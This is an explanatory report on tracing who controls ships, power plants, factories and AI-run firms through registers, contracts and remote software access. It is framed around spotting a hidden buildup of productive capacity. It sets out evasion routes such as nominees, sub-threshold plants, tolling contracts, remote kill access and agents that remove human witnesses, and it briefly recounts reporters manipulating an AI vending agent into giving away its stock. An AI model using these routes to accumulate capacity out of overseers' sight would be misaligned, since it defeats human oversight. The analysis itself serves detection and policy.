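Banks are supposed to provide a second check, since a company without an account can do little. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) reports on a companion study by the same three academics, who found that banks, too, accept customers with a high risk of financial crime. In both rounds of the shell company experiment, providers were about as willing to serve a risky customer as an ordinary one. A hostile buyer would probably look less suspicious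 than the researchers' invented customers, so providers' checks may give little warning. At ten approaches per company, setting up forty companies would take 400 emails, or far fewer if one willing provider supplied them all.

### Gaps in a register that starts from the asset

Most registers list companies but not what those companies own. The UK's Register of Overseas Entities is a partial exception. The government created it in 2022 to make foreign companies that hold British land disclose their real owners. An investigator can therefore start with a piece of land, such as a factory site, and look for the real owner of the company that holds it.

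In *Catch me if you can*, Advani, Poux and colleagues (2023) matched the Land Registry's data on property that overseas companies own in England and Wales with what those companies had told Companies House. Of 152,000 properties, 109,000 had no published information about who really owned them, according to the University of Warwick's 2023 summary of the study.

Some of that information exists in files that only the authorities can see. But LSE's *Over two thirds of properties held by overseas shell companies remain anonymous* (2023) reports that even law enforcement agencies did not know who owned 54,000 of the properties, or 35%. In 15,000 cases the company was missing from the register, and in another 39,000 it had not reported essential facts.

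In 87% of the cases where a company's owner was missing or hidden from the public, the law did not require disclosure. Rule-breaking accounted for 6% to 9%, and out-of-date or poorly documented records for the rest. Trusts were the largest reason, at 63%. Andy Summers, one of the study's authors, compares the register to a dam built halfway across a river. Heavier fines would do little to close the gap in disclosure, because an owner can use a trust, file honestly and still stay hidden. The government responded by asking whether it should open the trust files, according to the International Bar Association's *UK government consults on access to trust data*.

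The study measures missing entries, so it counts a property registered under a false name as having a published owner. About 43,000 properties, or 28%, had a published owner, but nobody knows how many of those owners are nominees. The public could therefore find the real owner of at most 28% of the properties. That share may have risen since, because later law changed the register. Tax Policy Associates' *Map showing UK properties owned by offshore companies* still refers to the 2023 study as the last detailed analysis, so the effect of the changes is largely unmeasured.

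### Following the money and finding who directs a plant

Governments built these registers to catch financial crime. Congress wanted the American one to combat money laundering, terrorist financing and tax fraud, according to Sidley's *U.S. FinCEN Issues Final Rule Ending Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirement*. Dan Rayfield, the Oregon attorney general who is leading the states' lawsuit, says in the Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rayfield Challenges Trump Administration’s Gift to Fraudsters and Tax Cheats* (2026) that the reporting exemption hurts investigators who rely on "following the money".

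Following the money works because a thief or tax evader wants to spend it in the end. However many companies it passes through, some of it has to come out as a house, a yacht or school fees, and each purchase gives investigators another chance to find a name. Someone who is building up productive capacity may never take any money out. If everything the plants earn is reinvested in more plants, no profits flow to a person at the end of the chain, and whoever controls the plants needs only to have their instructions followed.

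Late discovery of a false entry is a bigger problem for control of productive capacity than for tax. A tax office that uncovers one after four years can still bill the owner, with interest. But if capacity doubles every year, as in the faster forecasts for an automated economy, it grows sixteenfold in that time. The 28 or 30 days that companies have for filing would hardly matter compared with the years for which a false entry may go unnoticed.

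Registers do have one real advantage against a large buildup, which is that it takes many companies to hide one. Suppose that forty firms belong to the same principal and that each has, independently, a 5% chance of naming that person by mistake or through an honest clerk. The chance that at least two of them do so is

$$1-0.95^{40}-40\times0.05\times0.95^{39}\approx 60\%.$$

Two matching names among forty supposedly unrelated buyers would be a good reason to look at the other 38. For a scheme with only two firms, the chance of a match would be 0.25%. Assuming that mistakes are independent across firms is generous to the observer, since a careful principal would set up all forty in the same way and might make no mistakes at all. The observer must also be able to search by person in every register that lists the firms. Anyone can search the British register this way. In the EU, only officials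 and people with an accepted legitimate interest can, and for companies formed in the United States there may soon be no records left to search.

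## Visible assets with hidden owners: ships, factories and power plants

Someone tracking productive capacity often starts with an asset, such as a tanker in a satellite image or a new power line leading to a fenced site, and must link it to a company before a company register can help.

### Who owns and runs a ship

At the start of 2026 the world's merchant fleet had about 116,000 ships of at least 100 gross tons, according to *Maritime and other transport* (2026) by UNCTAD, the United Nations trade and development body. UNCTAD gives ownership shares only for the roughly 62,000 ships above 1,000 gross tons, because researchers do not always know who owns the smaller ones. Even these shares are by country and do not identify a person.

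One ship can involve five parties in five countries. The registered owner is the company that holds legal title to the ship, and that company has its own beneficial owner. The flag state is the country that registers the ship and whose law applies on board. A technical manager looks after crew, repairs and safety papers. The operator finds cargoes and decides where the ship sails, though it may own no part of the ship.

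International rules require disclosure of a ship's registered owner but not of its beneficial owner, as S&P Global's *Maritime State of Play report* (2026) explains. The registered owner's name often does little to identify the beneficial owner. In *Ownership and control of ships* (2003), a study of how owners stay anonymous, the OECD found that almost every ship under a flag of convenience (a register open to foreign owners) belongs to a shell company set up to own that one ship. Because the ship is the company's only asset, people with a claim against the company can usually recover no more than the ship is worth. Respectable shipowners use the same arrangement to avoid losing their other ships after an accident to one, so a single-ship company is weak evidence that anyone is hiding.

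A ship can be in plain sight and still leave nobody to hold responsible for the damage it causes. The tanker Caroline Bezengi ran aground in a marine reserve off Oman with 800,000 barrels of Russian crude on board. Its registered owner had already dissolved, and no insurer had come forward. FleetLeaks' *Shadow Tankers Rise* (2026) puts the cost of the cleanup at $200–500 million.

### Counting the shadow fleet

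Since December 2022 the G7 countries and their allies have let their companies ship and insure Russian crude only if it sells at or below a capped price. Exporters who wanted to charge more needed tankers without ties to those countries. People call these tankers the shadow fleet, a term that often also covers tankers carrying Iranian and Venezuelan oil in breach of sanctions.

The KSE Institute, a research body at the Kyiv School of Economics, regularly counts the shadow tankers that carry Russian oil. Its *What Is Left of the Shadow Fleet to Sanction?* (2026) identified 862 that had done so since the start of 2023, 695 of them since May 2025. According to its *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker* (2026), 184 of the 285 tankers Russia used in October 2026 were shadow tankers. S&P Global's *Maritime shadow fleet* (2025) gave a higher total of 940, which includes ships in the Iranian and Venezuelan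 trades, and the Atlantic Council cites a shipbroker's estimate of 1,140 from August 2025.

Most of this spread comes from differences in definition and period. KSE defines a shadow tanker as one with no links to the G7 or its allies. Analysts can apply this test without knowing who controls the ship, as long as they can rule out a Western owner, manager or insurer.

The ships are fairly easy to find. Large ships must carry a transponder that broadcasts their identity, position and speed, and receivers on shore and on satellites pick up the signals. A crew can switch the transponder off or make it send a false position, so analysts compare the signals with satellite images to spot tankers with no matching signal. Each hull also keeps the same seven-digit International Maritime Organization number through every change of name, flag and owner.

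An observer can follow a tanker almost continuously and still find only a company name, at another company's address, for its owner. FleetLeaks' *ZALIV ANIVA (IMO 9418494)* (2026) logged 942 episodes of loitering over 90 days and three gaps in the ship's signal. It lists the registered owner as White Agate Marine SPC, care of a ship manager called Dreamer Shipmanagement.

### How often the controller stays unknown

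In May 2023 S&P Global examined shipping companies that had started up in 2022 and had links to Russia. Their fleets included 880 ships that had called at Russian ports since the price cap began. For 511 of these, or 58%, S&P had no ultimate group owner on file. The share is probably lower among all ships, since these were new companies in a trade where many owners want to hide. An intelligence service might also have identified some owners that S&P's researchers had not found.

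*Russia's Shadow Fleet under Pressure*, from the Polish research institute PISM, describes the fleet as supervised by Russian special services and by large companies such as Rosneft and Sovcomflot. KSE's figures fit this description only partly. Rosneft was the leading seller, but it accounted for only 17% of the crude and 24% of the oil products that shadow tankers carried from August to October 2026. Chinese ship managers handled 39% of shadow exports in October and Russian ones 26%. The Chinese managers may take orders from Moscow, or they may work for anyone who pays. The difference matters for warning of a change in the fleet's use, because ships under one command can switch to another task together, whereas independent owners would each have to be persuaded or paid.

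In 2022 Sovcomflot, Russia's state shipping company, transferred assets to Sun Ship Management, a company in Dubai. By May 2023 the European Union had sanctioned Sun Ship because of this relationship. Finding the link therefore took at most 17 months, and perhaps much less, since EU analysts may have found it before the EU acted. This was an easy case, because the ships came from a well-known state fleet and investigators could follow the hulls. Even so, a fleet that doubled every year could have grown to more than two and a half times its size in 17 months.

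Gatik Ship Management, an Indian company that acquired many Russian-linked tankers in 2022, was harder to trace. S&P concluded that Gatik was not the tankers' ultimate owner. In April and May 2023, after media reports drew attention to Gatik, its fleet began to move into new companies, some of them outside India. At the same time, the number of tankers under Gabon's flag rose sharply. Investigators who had made progress on Gatik then had to trace new companies for the same ships.

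Governments have partly avoided the problem by sanctioning the ships themselves. Of KSE's 862 tankers, 583 were under sanctions in at least one jurisdiction by June 2026. FleetLeaks' *Russia's Shadow Fleet Defies Sanctions* (2026) recounts how British forces boarded the tanker Smyrtos in the English Channel that month. The ship was flying Cameroon's flag and carrying over 100,000 tonnes of crude from a Russian port. Officials can take such steps without knowing who ultimately owns a ship, because the cargo and the port already link it to the trade they want to stop. They have no similar evidence to link a warehouse full of general-purpose robots to a particular activity.

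Pressure can also lead ships to reveal a link they had hidden. *Under the Russian Flag* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, explains that the shadow fleet long used foreign flags to obscure its connection to Russia. RUSI's *Is the Shadow Fleet Rallying ‘Round the Russian Flag?* adds that weak registries made only limited checks on beneficial ownership. Then diplomats persuaded some of the flag countries to strike sanctioned tankers off their registers, and navies began to stop more ships without valid flags. The KSE Institute (2026) thinks both pressures probably contributed to a move to the Russian flag. The share of shadow fleet shipments under that flag rose from 19.5% in the first quarter of 2026 to 44% in October. These ships gave up some secrecy in exchange for a state's protection. A hostile group with no state behind it would gain no such protection by revealing itself.

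Even partial attribution may be useful. KSE found 194 tankers that the EU could still sanction, and 46 of them had carried 83% of the group's oil. An investigator with limited time could start with those 46.

### Power plants and grids

Power plants stay in one place, and grid operators need to know what the large ones produce so they can match supply to demand. Carbon Brief's *Tracking G7 climate progress with data from 116,095 power plants* describes a free database of 116,095 power units that the research group Global Energy Monitor compiled.

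The immediate owner of a plant is often a special purpose vehicle, a company set up to own that one project. Like a single-ship company, it limits losses. Lenders like it because they can lend against the income of one plant without worrying about the parent company's other debts.

Global Energy Monitor's *Global Energy Ownership Tracker* links such companies to their owners. Its researchers start with a plant's reported owner and trace upwards through every stake of 5% or more, using business registers, company reports and news articles. They do not search for the reported owner's subsidiaries, so if a source names the parent company, they may miss the project company that holds the plant. Of the 27,980 companies, governments and other bodies they have recorded, only 7.6% are listed on a stock exchange and so must publish much about their owners.

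The tracker also names a "parent" for each chain. *Bridging ESG data gaps* (Mowat and Kech, 2025) defines the parent as the lowest listed company in the chain. If there is none, the parent is the highest state-owned enterprise, and failing that the highest private company. Researchers do not name a person as parent if they can name a company. Under these rules, the Japanese power company JERA has two parents, Chubu Electric and Tokyo Electric, with half each. But one of Tokyo Electric's shareholders is a state-backed body that took a majority of its votes in 2012, after the Fukushima disaster. A user who reads only the list of parents would miss this body, which appears in the full ownership tree.

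Some ownership chains can be traced only as far as a nominee. Louis (2025), in *The Fossil Fuel Middlemen*, found that bank nominees held 69% of the shares in Origin Energy, one of Australia's largest energy companies, and that nominees obscured the ownership of more than 50 fossil fuel projects. Many of the investors behind the nominees are probably ordinary. For example, the pension fund AustralianSuper invested in Origin but did not appear among the shareholders in Origin's annual report. The identities of Origin's directors and managers are public, so the nominees do not hide who runs the plants from day to day. The hidden ownership would matter if several investors, each holding less than the 5% at which Australian law requires disclosure, were acting together.

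The same researchers supply ownership data to Climate TRACE, a coalition that estimates greenhouse gas emissions from individual sites. Climate TRACE covers about 745 million assets. Mowat (2026), in *Understanding and using Climate TRACE ownership data for emitting assets*, reports ultimate owners for about 26,000 of them, or one in 29,000, but these assets produce 32% of global emissions. For assets responsible for another 14%, the data include only the immediate owner.

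Researchers have thus concentrated on large polluters, which is more useful for climate policy than for warning that AI-run firms are gaining productive capacity. The ownership tracker covers coal, gas and bioenergy plants, steel and cement works, mines and pipelines, but not solar farms or robot factories. It also leaves out facilities below certain sizes. Outside Europe, the tracker for gas plants omits those under 50 megawatts, so someone could build twenty separate 49-megawatt plants, nearly a gigawatt in all, and none would be listed.

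Better identifiers should speed up some searches. In June 2026 GLEIF (2026), the foundation that oversees a worldwide system of company codes, announced a certified match between those codes and the tracker's own. Investigators can now connect a plant's owner to other datasets without guessing whether two similar names belong to one company. The codes identify companies but do not show who gives the orders or whether a supplier can switch off a plant's equipment remotely.

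### Factories and land

No worldwide database of factories matches the ones for ships and power plants. An investigator has to combine local records, each of which an office keeps for its own purposes:

- A land title gives the legal owner of the site. If that owner leases it out, the tenant decides what happens there and may not appear in the record.
- A building permit gives the applicant, often a developer or a project company. An environmental permit is usually more useful because regulators want an operator they can hold responsible, but the operator may be a contractor.
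- Customs records may show who shipped a machine and who received it. The recipient can be a freight agent, and in the United States companies can ask the government to keep their names out of public cargo manifests.
- A request for a grid connection can reveal a project's size and location before construction starts. Many grid operators publish the requests from power plants but keep those from large customers confidential.

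These records are most useful for detecting new construction. If the forty robot buyers from the opening example rented existing warehouses with adequate power supplies, they might need no new title, building permit or grid connection.

A 1978 US law requires foreign buyers of farmland to report their purchases to the Department of Agriculture within 90 days. In January 2024 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the department still collected these reports on paper and had counted the largest holding linked to China twice in its 2021 data. The department published the data once a year, but defence officials who review purchases for security risks wanted more detailed and more frequent information.

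Anyone with satellite images can measure the fields, but the department must know who owns the land to measure how much of it is foreign-held. Any mistake about an owner therefore makes the total wrong. If a foreign buyer uses an American nominee and files nothing, for example, the foreign total omits that land.

| Asset | Counting it | Naming its controller | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
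| Ships | Easy, with hull numbers, transponders and satellite images | Hard, because the registered owner is often a single-ship company | Owners can move ships to new companies and flags during an investigation |
| Power plants | Easy for large plants, harder for small ones | Often possible as far as a listed or state company, rarely to a person | Researchers assemble the chains from scattered sources, and nominees can end the trail |
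| Factories | Buildings are easy to see, but their possible output is harder to judge | Uncertain, because the operator on a permit may be a contractor | Separate offices hold the records |
| Farmland | Easy by area, hard by the owner's nationality | Depends on what buyers report | Paper forms and yearly publication |

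## Control through contracts and software instead of shares

The owner of a factory can sign away most decisions about it and still own it, without any change to the share register or the land title.

### Running a plant under contract

In a tolling agreement, a customer supplies the inputs and takes the output, and the plant's owner charges a fee for processing. Some refineries, smelters and gas-fired power stations work this way. At a tolled power station, the customer typically buys the gas, decides each day when the plant runs and sells the electricity. The owner maintains the plant and collects a payment for keeping it available.

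Contract manufacturing is similar, except that the customer's main contribution is a design. Apple hires other companies to assemble its iPhones and owns some of the machinery in their factories. A list of plants by owner would show that capacity under the assemblers, although Apple decides what and how much they build for it.

Several other arrangements also give an outsider power over a plant:

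- Under an exclusive long-term supply contract, the owner promises one buyer the plant's whole output for years and so cannot serve anyone else.
- Under a management contract, the owner hires another company to run the business. Marriott runs many hotels that belong to investors.
- A loan covenant is a promise to a lender, for example not to sell machines or spend above a limit without its consent. If the borrower defaults, some lenders may also install a new operator.
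- A plant that uses someone else's patented process or software may have to stop when the licence ends.
- The maker of a machine may be the only party able to repair it or update its software.

A tolling customer or a manager can tell the plant what to do. A lender or licensor can mostly only refuse consent, though that helps it bargain. Someone who wants to build up capacity in secret needs the power to give instructions, and a tolling or management contract gives them that power without a filing in an ownership register. Accounts are of limited help in identifying the customer, because international rules require a listed company to disclose that a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, but not to name that customer.

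### Who decides what the contract leaves out

In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) build a theory of the firm on the fact that no contract can cover every event. They distinguish specific rights, which a contract lists, from residual rights of control, which cover everything else. In their theory, owning an asset means holding the residual rights over it.

In their simplest example, a publisher orders a fixed number of copies from a printer. News then makes another print run profitable, but the contract doesn't provide for one. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print more. The two will probably agree on a price, since both can gain, but a printer who can refuse will get more of the money.

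This affects what people do beforehand. Suppose that publicity costing $6,000 would create demand for an extra run worth $10,000. The publicity is worthwhile, but a publisher who expects to give the printer half of the $10,000 would lose $1,000 and so will not pay for it. Buying the press would solve this problem, but the printer's manager would then have less reason to put effort into running it well. Hart developed the model further with John Moore. His *Incomplete Contracts and Control* concludes that it is sometimes efficient for one owner to hold all the residual rights and sometimes better to split them.

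In Grossman and Hart's theory, whether an insurance agent is called an employee or an independent agent matters little compared with who owns the client list. If the insurer owned the list and the other important assets, Grossman and Hart would consider an independent agent as much a part of the firm as an employee. In an automated factory, the equivalent asset might be the administrator password.

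Under this theory, the owner on record can refuse a hidden controller or ask for more money whenever something happens that the contract does not cover. Buying the plant would remove this risk but put the controller's name on the register. The controller could instead rely on a compliant nominee or on access to the plant's software. Software access can give someone the practical power to decide an unforeseen case without any legal right to do so.

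### How AI could move these rights to the centre

Friedrich Hayek argued against central planning in 1945 on the grounds that much useful knowledge is local and hard to pass on. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens this case by turning local know-how into data that people can copy and send, and by letting a headquarters process far more data at once.

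Their basic model has a headquarters and two local managers, each with a plant. The number $\lambda$, which is at least 1, measures how much more a manager's effort yields when headquarters directs both plants together. The number $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that effort's value, before any gain from coordination, that the manager could still achieve alone. The parties divide the gains according to what each adds to the possible coalitions. After cancelling the terms that are the same under both arrangements, the manager has a stronger incentive when headquarters owns the plants if

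$$\frac{\lambda}{6}>\frac{1}{6}+\frac{\alpha}{2},\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \lambda>1+3\alpha.$$

If a manager could do half as well alone, central ownership is better whenever joint direction multiplies the value of effort by more than 2.5, provided headquarters can use the managers' knowledge. If managers cannot pass on their knowledge, it is better in the model for them to own the plants. AI makes this knowledge transferable, so the 2.5 threshold applies again.

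With $N$ similar plants, of which headquarters has the capacity to coordinate only $K$, the condition becomes

$$\lambda>\frac{N}{K}\left(1+\frac{N+1}{N-1}\,\alpha\right).$$

With forty plants and $\alpha=0.2$, a headquarters that can handle ten of them needs a multiplier above 4.8 to guarantee that central ownership is better. If AI lets it handle all forty, the threshold falls to 1.2.

The early evidence fits the prediction but provides little information about AI in particular. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system at headquarters to tell shops when to mix dough and when to hand out samples. The company's co-founder said that a manager's job was "to execute the plan – not to plan". Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that local managers may handle rare situations better, that signals take time to travel, and that laws may require a human decision on the spot. The argument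 can even support the opposite conclusion if AI makes headquarters' own knowledge easy to copy to each plant.

The model is about who should own the plants, but the same two changes also make it easier to direct plants that someone else owns. A party with live data from forty factories could send each one instructions under a management contract without buying shares in any of them.

### What accountants count as control

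Accountants have to decide which companies belong in a group's accounts, so they need a test that works when shares are a poor guide. Under the international standard IFRS 10, in force since 2013, an investor controls another entity if it meets three conditions:

- It has power, meaning existing rights that let it direct the activities that most affect the entity's returns.
- It has exposure or rights to variable returns, which rise and fall with the entity's performance.
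- It can use its power to affect those returns.

The last condition links the other two. A fund manager who makes all the decisions for an ordinary fee may still be the investors' agent, in which case the manager does not control the fund.

Under IFRS 10, a contract can give one company power over another, but rights that are only protective do not. A lender's veto over unusual spending, for example, protects the loan without letting the lender run the business. Economic dependence alone is not enough either, so a customer that could ruin a supplier by leaving does not control it unless the customer has other rights.

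The test would miss someone who directs a plant but takes no return from it, so it is more useful for accounting than for warning of hidden control. Power is the condition that matters for attributing control.

American rules were easier to evade until Enron, an energy trading company, collapsed in 2001. A company could keep a special-purpose entity out of its accounts if an independent investor controlled the entity and had put in equity worth at least 3% of its assets. Nearly all the rest could be debt. Enron used such entities to hide borrowing and report profits. An Enron employee ran one of them, Chewco, and part of its supposed outside equity depended on cash from a joint venture that Enron had helped to set up. In November 2001, weeks before filing for bankruptcy, Enron admitted that Chewco had not met the conditions. Including Chewco and the joint venture in the accounts cut Enron's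 reported profits for 1997–2000 by about $400 million in total and raised its reported debt for each of those years by more than $500 million.

In 2003 the American accounting standard-setter issued rules for "variable interest entities", in which votes are a poor guide to control. At first, the company that stood to bear most of the entity's expected losses or receive most of its expected gains had to include it in its accounts. Since 2010 the main test has been whether a company directs the entity's most important activities and has a potentially significant share of its losses or gains. This test is similar to the one in IFRS 10.

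### Chinese companies tied to foreign investors by contract

The American term "variable interest entity" now also describes a common way of investing in China, which restricts foreign ownership in fields such as internet services. Foreign investors buy shares in a holding company, often in the Cayman Islands. The holding company's Chinese subsidiary signs contracts with an operating company that has the necessary licences and belongs to Chinese citizens, usually the founders. The contracts give the subsidiary the operating company's profits as fees, the owners' votes and an option to buy their shares if the law allows. The holding company then includes the operating company in the group's accounts, although the foreign investors own none of it.

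Alibaba's payment business, Alipay, shows how such contracts can fail. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, had moved Alipay into a Chinese company that he controlled, while contracts kept it tied to Alibaba. In early 2011 he ended the contracts, saying that the central bank would not readily license a payment company under foreign control. Yahoo, which owned about 43% of Alibaba, said it learned only afterwards that he had done so, and it had no practical way to take Alipay back. Under a settlement that July, Alibaba would receive between $2 billion and $6 billion if Alipay later went public or changed hands.

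In 2010 GigaMedia, a Taiwanese company, tried to remove the head of its Chinese games business, T2CN, who kept the company seals and registration certificates. A company seal works much like an authorised signature in China, so GigaMedia could not run the business without the seals and certificates, and it stopped including T2CN in its accounts.

In both cases the contracts worked until the person in China stopped cooperating. A foreign party that secretly directed factories through such contracts would face the same risk, and a local owner who fell out with it might also expose it.

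### What investigators have found about remote access

A machine's maker often keeps access to it after the sale, which may give the maker power the buyer never meant to grant. Solar inverters, which turn the direct current from panels into the alternating current that grids use, are the best-studied case. The IEA's *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026) explains that modern inverters are usually online and that someone with access may be able to control the equipment connected to them. China has about 80% of the world's capacity to make inverters for solar and battery installations.

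In May 2025 Reuters reported on undocumented communication devices in Chinese-made inverters. The US Department of Energy's laboratories then inspected about 30 inverters, according to pv magazine's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices in Chinese solar* (2026). The department found no definitive evidence of malicious wireless functions. In two cases the communications differed from the documentation, but the department judged both differences unintentional and not malicious. The sample is too small to rule out a rare hidden device. If one inverter in a hundred had one, a random sample of 30 would include no such inverter about 74% of the time.

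If a machine's ordinary software can stop it, no hidden hardware is needed. In late 2024, some inverters from the Chinese company Deye stopped working in the United States. Deye told heise online's *Photovoltaics* that an automatic authorisation check had triggered a message on a few devices that distributors were not allowed to sell there. It denied controlling them remotely, and the incident does not establish that anyone at Deye sent a command. But by Deye's account, its software was still checking whether customers could use machines they had bought.

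*Solutions for PV Cyber Risks to Grid Stability* (2025), which the consultancy DNV wrote for the trade body SolarPower Europe, reports simulations suggesting that a targeted compromise of 3 gigawatts of solar capacity could have significant effects on the European grid. More than a dozen Western and non-Western manufacturers control far more than that. But DNV assumed that any remote access includes the power to start, stop and reprogram an inverter. It based this assumption on weak access controls it had seen at real sites, and it acknowledges that the assumption will not hold everywhere. The simulations illustrate what a capable attacker might do, but they are not evidence that a manufacturer plans to do it.

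Outsiders may be able to use the same channels. The security firm Jakkaru found a flaw in AP Systems microinverters that could have let someone shut down large numbers of them at once, according to pv magazine's *AI-enabled hacks expose remote shutdown risk in microinverters* (2026). AP Systems says it has since updated its security. PV Tech reports that the grid operator lost remote control of Polish energy sites in a December 2025 attack, but the sites stayed connected and the attackers caused little disruption to production.

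The same question arises for vehicles. Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where they had no outside connection. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* reports that the Chinese manufacturer Yutong could reach its bus's battery and power control system over the mobile network, and could in theory stop the bus. The other bus, which was Dutch, did not receive updates over the network. Yutong replied in Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations* that updates need the operator's approval and do not affect vehicle control. The two accounts conflict on what the access can do, but Ruter did not report that Yutong had ever stopped a bus. Ruter found that the connection was easy to isolate, and it is adding a delay so that it can inspect updates before they reach the buses.

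Governments have acted on the possibility of misuse. In a notice of 28 July 2026, the US communications regulator put foreign-made inverters and advanced robots on its list of security risks, which prevents new models from getting the authorisation they need (FCC, 2026). The underlying security assessment warns that someone could "remotely commandeer the robots". A second notice, of 20 August, limits the inverter entry to grid-connected models that can communicate remotely (FCC, 2026). The rule depends mostly on where a device and its parts come from, which is an imperfect test of who can send the device commands. Lithuania has restricted remote control directly since May 2025 and extended its rules to existing installations a year later.

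Cutting off the manufacturer completely could leave security flaws unfixed. The FCC has therefore waived some of its restrictions so that listed devices already authorised can still receive protective updates.

### One factory with four parties

Suppose A owns 100% of a factory that makes delivery drones. B takes 90% of the output for 15 years and sets the production schedule. C, a lender, can veto spending above a limit. D made the machines and can stop them through software.

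A employs the staff and maintains the building, but in normal times B decides what the plant makes each week, within the contract. C's veto is probably only protective under IFRS 10, unless the limit is so low that the veto covers the ordinary budget. Whether B controls company A in the accounting sense depends on B's other rights and on who gains or loses when drone prices change. B might instead be leasing the plant. Under IFRS 16, the lease standard, a customer leases an identified asset if it directs the asset's use and gets substantially all the benefits from it, and 90% of the output may count as substantially all.

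If B wants armed drones but the contract covers only delivery drones, A can refuse because it holds the residual right. But B provides most of A's income, and if B withholds payment, A may run out of cash before a court rules. Even if A gives in, it needs C's consent to pay for retooling. B can therefore direct the factory's current work by itself, but it needs A and C to agree, willingly or under pressure, to change what the factory makes. This limits the contract's usefulness for a secret buildup unless A and C also answer to B.

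In an emergency, legal rights matter less than who can act within minutes. D can stop the machines remotely, and A's staff can cut the power. B can cancel its orders, but someone at the plant still has to carry out the cancellation. If D stops the machines and A wants them running, the outcome depends on whether A's engineers can disconnect them from the network and restart them with local software. Stopping a factory is much easier than directing it. To make it produce something else, D would have to reprogram the machines and would still depend on B's supplies and, unless the factory ran without workers, on A's workers.

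These parties leave different traces. A's name is on the land title. C's may be in a public record too, because lenders in Britain and the United States commonly register their claims on a borrower's assets. Customs papers or delivery lorries might lead to B. D's name may be on every machine, but learning what D can make the machines do requires access to a machine and someone able to test it.

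## Who directs a firm run by AI agents

The four parties to the drone factory were all companies, and an investigator who reached the right one could expect to find people making its decisions. In an AI-run firm, AI agents make the day-to-day decisions. An AI agent is software that pursues a goal, for example by placing orders or hiring staff, without waiting for a person to approve each step. Even if the owners on record are real, honest and easy to find, they may be unable to explain what the firm did last week.

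### Four roles that one person used to fill

Suppose one of the forty robot buyers is a repair shop run by a single mechanic. She owns the shares, is the registered director, decides which jobs to take, and can close the business. Larger companies have always divided these four roles among several people. AI agents are taking over decisions about which work to do, while the other three roles mostly stay with whoever held them before.

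| Role | Can an AI agent fill it today? | Where an outsider could look |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | No, because it is not a legal person | Share register |
| Officer on paper | Not as director of an American corporation | Company register |
| The one who decides | Yes | Internal messages and the agent's logs |
| The one who can stop the firm | Partly, if it holds the passwords | Contracts and access rights |

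*Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (Fagan 2026), an article on property law, points out that American corporate law requires directors to be human. Several parties may be able to stop a firm run by AI agents. The owner can dissolve it, the hosting company can switch off its servers, the developer of the AI model can withdraw access, and a bank can freeze its account. Any of them could do so without knowing what the firm is doing.

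Replacing human managers and clerks also removes potential witnesses. If 200 employees know a firm's real purpose and each independently has a 1% chance per year of telling an outsider, the chance that at least one does so within a year is $1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%$. With five employees, it is about 5%. A firm run by AI may keep far better records than one run by people, but outsiders see them only if someone with access hands them over or an authority demands them.

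### What AI-run businesses have done so far

The best-known example is Andon Market, a small shop in San Francisco that the startup Andon Labs opened in April 2026. An AI agent called Luna decides on stock, prices and daily operations and hires the staff, according to Quinn (2026) in *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test*. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cites a September report by the news site SFGate that found no customers and fast-growing losses. Schäfer, in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco*, also reports losses but says the employees are satisfied.

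In August, headlines reported that the shop's AI manager, Luna, had fired someone. The employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the policy it wrote and that someone had to remind it of the rules. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) explains that Luna then recommended dismissal, and that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. It also notes that AI agents have difficulty acting without direct prompts. In terms of the four roles, Luna proposed the dismissal and people kept the final say, so the headlines overstated Luna's part in deciding.

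An earlier experiment matters more for attribution. Andon Labs had handled the hardware and software for an AI-run vending machine. Reporters from the Wall Street Journal manipulated the agent into giving away its entire stock, and the business went bankrupt. For a while, its customers were directing the business, although they held no share, office or password. The agent's conversation logs would have led an investigator to them, whereas tracing the machine to its owner would have identified the wrong party.

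These experiments are small, and their makers benefit from the attention. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the shop beyond marketing Andon Labs. Still, the experiments show that an AI agent can make the decisions on most days while depending on people for memory, prompting and anything with legal consequences. They are little evidence of how long that dependence will last, because newer models may need less help.

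### Companies with no human members

In 2014 the American law professor Shawn Bayern described how a company could end up with no human owner. He used the limited liability company, or LLC, whose owners are called members and whose operating agreement can set its own rules for how the company runs. In Fagan's account of the steps, one person forms an LLC, adopts an operating agreement that obliges the company to do whatever a particular program specifies, and then withdraws as a member. The company keeps its property and contracts, but it has no members, and the software determines what it does.

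Whether the company can remain without members depends on the rules for dissolving it. Under the Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law for US states, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members. The act lists grounds for dissolution that an operating agreement cannot override, such as fraud and illegality, but having no members is not among them. On this reading, the founder could override the 90-day rule in the operating agreement. New York's law offers more direct support for this, allowing 180 days "or such other period as is provided in the operating agreement".

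The gap may be a drafting oversight rather than a permission, and lawyers disagree about it. Fagan sets out the case for the loophole in a long footnote, but writes in the main text that the law probably prohibits entities without human managers. Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents*, are bolder. They cite a 2023 essay in which John Nay, the head of Norm Ai, argued that several states' laws do not clearly rule out a company run by an AI agent with no person in charge.

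A further, practical objection is that a founder who wants software to run a company does not need to withdraw. A founder who stays on as a member but never looks at the company gives the software just as much freedom. A company without members also attracts attention when a bank asks who its beneficial owner is, so a careful hidden controller would pay a nominee to be the member.

Lynn LoPucki, another American law professor, took Bayern's idea as a warning. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2017) he argued that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where having nobody to punish is an advantage. He also argued that governments would struggle to stop them. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, so they cannot tell which ones have no human controller. Companies can also move to another jurisdiction, so a government that imposes costly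 rules loses fees to one that doesn't.

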